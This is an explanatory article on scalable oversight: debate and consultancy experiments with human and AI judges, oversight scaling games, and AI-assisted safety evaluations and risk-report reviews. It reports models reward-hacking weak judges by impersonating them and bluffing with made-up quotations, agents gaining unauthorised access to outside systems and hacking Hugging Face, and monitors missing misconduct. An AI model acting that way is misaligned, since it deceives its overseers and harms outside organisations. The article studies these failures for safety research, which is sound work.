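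Some judges read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. For instance, a judge might read about the 1970s policy and then say whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed judges' underlying beliefs, their answers to the related question should improve too. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the result was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers nevertheless conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because judges who answered the question they had read about scored almost the same, at 57.6%. But the uncertainty range for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is compatible with full transfer and with none.

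Judges' confidence after the debate was more informative. Among people who read a debate on the question they then answered, 61% were right overall, and 74% of those at least 75% confident were right. Raising the cut-off to 85% confidence left only 28% of the verdicts and barely improved accuracy, to 75%, so an office that relied only on confident judges would still find that about a quarter of the verdicts it accepted were wrong.

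Most judges also had little attachment to their mistaken beliefs, because the researchers chose unfamiliar topics. They made this choice partly because people tend to hold strong opinions on questions without agreed answers. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves from specialised sources, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them.

### Three judges instead of one

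The same researchers tested juries by combining verdicts that people had already given separately. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.028).

The percentages correspond to 72 groups, so weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more groups than simple voting did (47 instead of 45). Individual judges in the same data were already right 61% of the time after a debate, so most of the accuracy came from the debates, and voting added between one and four points.

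Before the debates, individuals were right a little under half the time and majority votes only 43% of the time, as the theory of juries predicts when most people share a mistake. The debates raised most people's accuracy above 50%, and voting then began to help.

Letting judges talk to one another did not improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four people, with a neutral coordinator, discussed their verdicts for up to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussions with two AI models taking opposite sides raised accuracy by three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. When AI models replaced the human judges, debate gave no consistent gain.

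### Judges who expect the system to be right

Evaluators can also be biased about the system rather than the question. Recchia and colleagues point out that people hired to evaluate a model may assume it is very capable, since otherwise nobody would pay them to check it. They then notice evidence for the model's answers and overlook evidence against them.

Ordinary consultancy experiments don't test for this, because the consultant is wrong half the time, so the judge has no reason to trust it. Recchia and colleagues instead told 192 people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants first answered alone, then chatted freely with the AI and answered again.

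Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the AI gave. The shortfall was significant (p = 0.007), so their scrutiny reduced accuracy overall.

Recchia and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One was to show half the participants an argument for each answer before the chat, a kind of one-round debate. These participants scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, a difference that chance could explain. But they were more sceptical of the AI. After the chat, the odds they gave to its answer had risen about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. They were also clearly more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. However, their confidence matched their accuracy less well than the other participants' did.

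The other remedy was a £6 bonus, which half the participants knew they could earn if an AI that imitated their style of questioning became at least ten points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on their answers, and nobody earned it.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions in the AI's responses, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the AI switched to supporting the right answer when the participant asked.

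In a second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and after their research both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This is discouraging for human evaluators, who are often told to look things up. Telling judges to disregard what they have been told may not work either, because *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that such instructions can also remove helpful corrections when the judges are AIs.

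Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had scored higher on exam questions with an AI's help than either the AI or the participants had alone. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. But people probably also chat longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. If participants did mostly rely on what they already knew, the gain will shrink as models come to know everything their judges know, and it is weak evidence about whether judges can catch mistakes.

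A safety evaluator looks for rare failures in a system that is usually fine, so a method that helps only when the AI is wrong could be useful even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. A fairness auditor comparing rates between two groups needs errors to fall evenly on both, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

### Arguments that exploit the judge

The debaters in these experiments argued for their side without trying to exploit any weakness in the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one debater does. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used slanted rhetoric, sometimes to accuse the real culprit and sometimes to accuse an innocent suspect. The facts of the case stayed the same.

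Verdicts shifted by 8.6 points towards the slanted side, whether or not that side was right. The 95% interval, 2.9 to 14.2 points, excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Only 30% of the judges who could have noticed the slant identified the side using it. Those judges voted for that side less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%). However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have noticed the slant because they had already voted against that side.

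Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That comparison used only four stories, and the order was fixed within each story, so the difference may be due to two of the stories being harder.

The researchers told the AIs to use slanted rhetoric and kept only the debates in which it swayed at least one of six AI models. The experiment therefore shows that people are susceptible to such rhetoric, but not how often a debater trained to win would discover it on its own.

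### An auditor who shares the stereotype

None of these experimenters tested a stereotype, so any conclusion about an auditor who shares the stereotype being audited is an inference. The researchers who ran the 507-person experiment say that questions like this need different measures, such as bias and fairness, and they plan to address them in a separate paper.

In the earlier hiring audit, a reviewer suspicious of career breaks wrongly labels 20 good women as unsuitable, which shrinks a ten-point gap to about one. If the reviewer is as sure of these labels as the most confident COVID-19 judges were of their answers, and debate corrects the same proportion of mistakes, a third, then about 13 wrong labels remain and the audit reports a gap of a little over four points. The assistant still passes under a five-point limit. This calculation leaves out the correct labels that debate would overturn,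 a share that was 13% among equally confident judges.

Stereotypes could be harder to correct than a guess about supersonic aircraft. Someone who has doubted people with career breaks for twenty years is more attached to the belief, and may not know that it is affecting the verdict. Debate can still help when the stereotype rests on a fact the judge can check, such as whether an applicant kept her licence during the break. It will help less if the only evidence is managers' ratings, because the debater defending the rejection can quote a biased rating accurately.

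An auditor also judges hundreds of files. If a debate corrects the verdict on one woman's file without changing the belief behind it, the auditor will make the same mistake on the next file. The statistically insignificant transfer result does not settle whether debate changes that belief, and it is the most important result for anyone who hopes to debate a sample of cases and let the auditor judge the rest alone.

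A reviewer who already doubts the applicant has a further reason to uphold the rejection if they think the assistant is usually right. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges who started out wrong and heard an advisor argue for the same wrong answer were still wrong at the end 81% of the time. An auditor who hears only the vendor's explanation of each rejection is in much the same position, so requiring an opposing argument for every rejection is probably worthwhile. The results of Recchia and colleagues suggest that it would help most on the decisions the assistant got wrong.

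Choosing the judges may help more than improving the arguments. The COVID-19 researchers asked people about their general beliefs before showing them any claim. An audit office could do the same with its reviewers, then compare the verdicts of those who distrust career breaks with those of the others. A large difference would show that the verdicts depend on who gives them. If nearly all the available reviewers share the stereotype, there won't be two groups to compare, but the office could still test reviewers the way auditors test hiring software, by giving them the same file under a man's name and a woman's name. This test requires no answer key, but it would miss a reviewer who penalises career breaks equally in both sexes when mostly women take them.

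## Experiments in which weaker AI models replace the human judge

The first test of amplification had no human judge. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained models on algorithmic tasks, where a programmer can specify exactly how to split a question into smaller ones. For example, a model might be asked where a card ends up after a machine shuffles a deck the same way 64 times. If it can answer for 32 shuffles, it can do so twice, using the first answer as the starting position for the second. The models learned complex behaviour efficiently from answers to smaller questions like these, with no outside reward for getting the final answer right.

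The experiment shows that the training loop can work. It doesn't test how well a person can split questions that have no exact rule for splitting them, such as a virologist's question about whether a protocol would work or an auditor's question about whether a hiring assistant treats older women fairly. The people in the relay programming trial and in Ought's film-review experiment found this kind of splitting hard.

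### Why researchers use AI judges

Later experimenters replaced the human judge with an AI model weaker than the debaters, mainly to reduce cost. The researchers who collected 507 human verdicts on unfamiliar science also collected more than 75,000 from AI models. Training a model by debate takes far more verdicts still, because each attempt needs at least one. Experimenters can also set the capability gap between judge and debaters by choosing a weaker or stronger judge, which is hard to do with people.

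Developers already use AI models to grade other models' answers during training. An experiment with an AI judge tests that practice directly, without using the judge as a substitute for a human.

The experiments are weaker evidence about people. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the main difficulty is simulating the gap that will exist when people supervise superhuman AI. Hiding information from the judge doesn't weaken its reasoning. A weaker model reasons less well, but it may make arithmetic mistakes that a person would catch and know facts that few people know. It has also learned from much the same text as the debaters, so it may share their blind spots. GPT-4o often reached different verdicts from the human COVID-19 judges it was imitating.

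### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses about five million model calls to compare debate, consultancy and direct answering, where the judge answers without AI help. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges, from Gemma 7B, the weakest, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

The questions came from nine sets, 128 from each, and every question had two possible answers. In three sets the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, as in the story experiments. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. The last set combined text with images.

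Debate beat consultancy on every set. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

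Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. With the two judges that best represent oversight, debate helped a little or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. This suggests that an auditor who can get an applicant's file and has time to read it should do so instead of listening to two AIs debate it.

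The researchers remain hopeful, partly because the judge models had probably had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, so training them as judges might help. Most changes to the set-up didn't improve accuracy. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and having the debaters use the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help. Asking the judge to reason step by step before ruling made no difference or made it less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied more on its own reasoning than on the debaters'. Stronger debaters did make the judge more accurate, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found in debates about stories.

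### Judges who believe whatever the AI tells them

Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its side. It chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong.

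When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher than with the consultant alone, and it was lower for weaker judges. A safety evaluator might still accept rejecting more right answers in order to catch more wrong ones.

A judge can also score well on accuracy without evaluating the AI's answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) considers a hypothetical method in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. Current models usually pick the right answer, so this would beat any method with a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight. In the paper's sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time.

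One proposed measure is how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If a judge gives a truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the measure is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the measure is zero. In a small test with 100 maths problems and GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate did best. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without help, apparently because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead.

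This objection applies to a recent rival of debate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI advisers work together to find the point on which their disagreement turned. Either adviser could adopt the other's answer at any turn, up to a limit of five. The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which the two had started out disagreeing and exactly one was right. They tried two pairs of advisers with two weak judges, which gave these averages:

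| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each adviser's separate argument | 57.0% |
| The advisers' attempt to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Exactly one adviser was right each time, so a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%, about the same as with a debate. The gain from cooperation came almost entirely from the advisers, who reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the stronger adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the cooperative method did.

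Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges and lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. A judge that can follow an argument benefits from hearing the advisers disagree, while one that can't does better if they agree on an answer first.

The method assumes honest advisers. In a safety evaluation, the evaluators often want to find out whether the AI is honest, among other things. In a fairness audit, two honest advisers could still agree on a stereotype both learned from their training data, and the judge would see only that they agreed.

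### The critic has to be better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. The same model, acting as critic, then argued that the solution was right or wrong, whichever it believed. A weaker model of the same family decided whether the solution was correct, with nothing hidden from it. The comparison setup had no critic.

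The researchers scored the judges with F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, which penalises a judge that approves everything. They also read transcripts to estimate how often judges that gave a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in F1 points | Share of correct verdicts the judge checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
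| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken, tending to summarise its claims instead of testing them. There were only five pairs, and the critic had an advantage only when the judge also kept checking, so the results can't show which condition matters more. The larger Qwen pair's gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

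Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

The judges in the three successful pairs came within three points of the critic's own score. A weak judge therefore becomes about as accurate as the critic and repeats its mistakes. The experiment gave the critic no incentive to mislead the judge.

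Rebuttals brought no benefit, and a single critique produced the same verdict as the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This fits poorly with the proofs, in which each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no benefit from extra turns, but suggest that their questions may have been too easy to need them.

An evaluation team could run a similar check on its own staff before relying on debate. It would give the critic and an unaided evaluator the same protocols with known faults, then see whether the critic does better and whether evaluators test its objections. Fairness auditors could do this only for factual questions, such as whether an applicant holds a licence.

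### What happens as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models of different strengths play four games, with one side overseeing and the other trying to defeat the oversight. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. A player 400 Elo points ahead of an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

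| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success against a model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

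The success rate is much higher for debate than for the other three games, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

The percentages are predictions from lines fitted to the results, so their accuracy depends on the fit. In the actual code games, even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers, which is hard to reconcile with a reviewer who succeeds only 10% of the time. Stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked but weren't better at hiding them. Engels and colleagues add that people would often find these backdoors obvious, so a human reviewer might have done better than the AI ones.

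Debate produced one encouraging result on a set of questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. The researchers expected the second finding because the debaters oppose each other.

Their estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer would have a 400-point edge in the game against an equally capable model, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Against a model 800 points more capable, the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds about 9% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each check succeeds half the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each check succeeds about 76% of the time and all four succeed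 about 33% of the time, the highest rate for any number of steps. If the overseer has no edge against an equal, extra steps only lower the odds.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but if each model in the chain has inherited the same blind spot, a flaw that gets past one check may get past all of them.

These games are more relevant to safety evaluations than to fairness audits, because in each of them a model is trying to defeat the oversight. A biased hiring assistant usually isn't trying to deceive anyone, and its auditor has to worry about deception by the vendor instead.

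### Training a model against a weaker judge

The experiments above used existing models prompted to argue. Training models by debate makes judge hacking much more likely, because a model rewarded for winning verdicts will learn whatever tactics persuade the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had already found that training debaters to win made AI judges more accurate, by about 4% according to the Google DeepMind paper. Training a consultant to persuade without an opponent had no such effect.

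*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent judge hacking. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts are the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used an answer key only to measure results. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

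In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it. In debate, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge ruled. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. If six favoured the solution, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. The impersonation appeared about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost every time by 60%. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. The model's reward kept rising while its actual accuracy fell.

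With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and training on the answer key, about 45% of the gap. That gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy held up as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when a model's accuracy has peaked, so it can't know when to stop training. Many of the labels that fairness audits need have no answer key either, so a method that stays accurate as training continues would be valuable there. But the researchers warn that when no objective answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible or flattering arguments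 from sound ones.

The critic also learned to hack the judge, and the researchers needed several restrictions to prevent this. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's. Using an outside critic that didn't learn alongside the model, or allowing draws, gave results similar to the baseline or worse. They think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

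These restrictions kept the critic from dominating, but they didn't make it honest. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to attack, but after training both raised the same petty objections. With a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to reply in under 50 words, the critic made up quotations and bluffed, and the judge easily believed it.

When the solution's author could reply to the critic, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with a single critique. Rebuttals may therefore matter once a critic has learned to bluff in training, although they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues tested untrained debaters.

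The word limit can keep a critique from explaining a subtle error. A non-specialist judging a pathogen protocol, for example, might need far more than 150 words to understand why one step matters. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned this only slowly, although the same model easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so its difficulty was in persuading the weak judge.

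The evidence on training is also divided. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose in that experiment, but judge hacking got worse because the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training. That may explain the difference, but no one has yet tested this.

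### People and AI models as judges of the same topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human and AI judges on the same debates about unfamiliar science. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). In most of the settings tested with AI judges, debate brought no gain comparable to the human one. The paper concludes that the benefits of debate may not carry over to weaker AI supervisors, which would be a problem for anyone planning to automate oversight.

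The difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4 may come largely from their starting accuracy. Judges who start at 41% have many more wrong verdicts for a debate to correct. Suppose that a debate corrects 38% of wrong verdicts and overturns 14% of right ones, whoever the judge is. Accuracy would then rise from 41.3% to about 58% for people and fall from 85.3% to about 79% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures almost exactly match the actual results, so the two could be equally good at judging debates.

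GPT-5.2 did better than those rates predict. Its gain means it corrected at least 37% of its wrong verdicts, and a larger share if it abandoned more than a few of its right ones. But the p-values for both models are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so neither change is well established.

Starting accuracy may not fully explain the difference between human and AI judges. The researchers tried several ways of giving AI judges false general beliefs, so that they would begin with the mistakes a person might make, but the results remained mixed. A clean test would match people and models on their accuracy before the debate, then compare how many verdicts each group corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong.

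The capability gap also matters when choosing a judge, because a model that already gets 85% of the answers right is a poor stand-in for a member of the public who gets 41%. The human results are the better guide for an audit office that will use human reviewers, even though the groups were small. An office that wants an AI judge would have to test the particular model, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began within half a point of each other and moved in opposite directions.

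Voting had slightly improved the accuracy of human judges, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels, even as the panels grew. In panels of similar models, a lone judge with the right answer switched to a wrong one more often than a lone judge with a wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the judge with the right answer had been more confident. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed. A safety team or audit office that uses a panel of AI judges should therefore avoid filling it with copies of one model.

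## What people still decide in AI-assisted safety evaluations

Developers and outside evaluators already use AI models to read transcripts, flag suspicious behaviour and criticise other models' work, because they have far more material than people could read. Most of this is simpler than debate. A model reads, and a person decides what to read, how far to trust the model's report and what follows from it.

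### From code critics to transcript readers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI experiment with AI critics, in which a model learned to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted bugs in the programs and wrote the criticism an alert reviewer would have given, so the model could train on known answers. On code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred the model's criticism to that of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports, so their contribution was largely to filter out its errors.

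Models have since become much better at finding bugs, and the difficult ones are now those that cause no visible failure. For example, a program may show a customer somebody else's invoice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs in which a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The simplest worked best. Whether a finding is a bug still depends on what the developers wanted the program to do.

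METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, used AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out as it worked. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. An AI that reads transcripts can't tell whether the company supplied the right ones. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

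Debate has added little to this work so far. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was barely better than a single AI judge at spotting planted flaws in research. The gain from splitting the task among many agents was within the noise.

### Reading 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, using AI agents to search for the relevant ones.

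Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

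Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the wider search. A scan that catches only 70% of incidents would still catch all four about 24% of the time. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. People had to decide which transcripts to include, what would count as a sign of internet access and how serious an incident had to be. The first search went wrong in choosing which transcripts to include, so even a perfect reader would never have seen the missing ones.

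People delegated much more of the judgment in an investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's AI agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes the six days that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent on OpenAI's premises. Wijk works for METR, as does Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

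The investigators had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often split the work among nested teams of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits. This arrangement resembles amplification without the training, and people see only the information that reaches the top level.

The investigators received more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. They tried to check it by hand, but a few lines from a transcript mean little without context, and they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". Some errors went unnoticed for a while. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make that agent's conduct look better than it was. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it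 lied to them but aren't confident they would have noticed.

They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI.

One of their checks was much easier to interpret. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The results indicated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Random sampling works well for checking whether a record is complete, but it helps less in determining what the agents were trying to do, because someone still has to interpret each sampled case.

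People had also decided what to investigate. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out how well the safeguards had worked and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer eventually has to turn such findings into a judgment about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July. It splits the argument into eight claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.

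This is a form of decomposition, but the pieces still call for judgment. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments. It says its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experience with deliberately adversarial training and the details of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

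The combined strength of the four arguments depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. If "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, a reader who starts from even odds would end up at about 0.2%, provided the arguments are independent. But if a model that recognises tests could defeat all four, together they might be only slightly stronger than the best of them, which would leave the probability at about 10%. People have to judge which figure is closer to the truth, because no software settles it.

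In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Barnes had described the obfuscated arguments problem six years earlier. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could follow its reasoning and read examples missing from the public version, but they lacked the employee-like access that Anthropic has since given some METR staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

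They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples had led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If monitoring often misses misconduct, a clean record is only weak evidence that there was none.

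People can agree with a conclusion while doubting most of the case for it. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that would try to cause one, is capable of it and gets past the safeguards. If reviewers are sure there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the model is capable, they can put the total risk at 1 in 100 or lower without knowing anything about its aims or the safeguards. If a later model has a 1 in 2 chance of being capable, the same reasoning shows only that the risk is 1 in 2 or lower.

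Capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) noted in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would run into this difficulty with measurement.

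Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. Claude, the model family being assessed, was also one of the reviewers of the risk assessment. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, draws attention to lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

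The reviewers had reached a similar split verdict in May. METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development, with catastrophic results, was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions. It also noticed that the summary counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. An evaluator who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed these flaws in the evidence.

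For a further review in November, METR had much fuller access, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People at Anthropic wrote that threshold and had revised the threshold for automated research since the previous risk report. There is a separate dispute over who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

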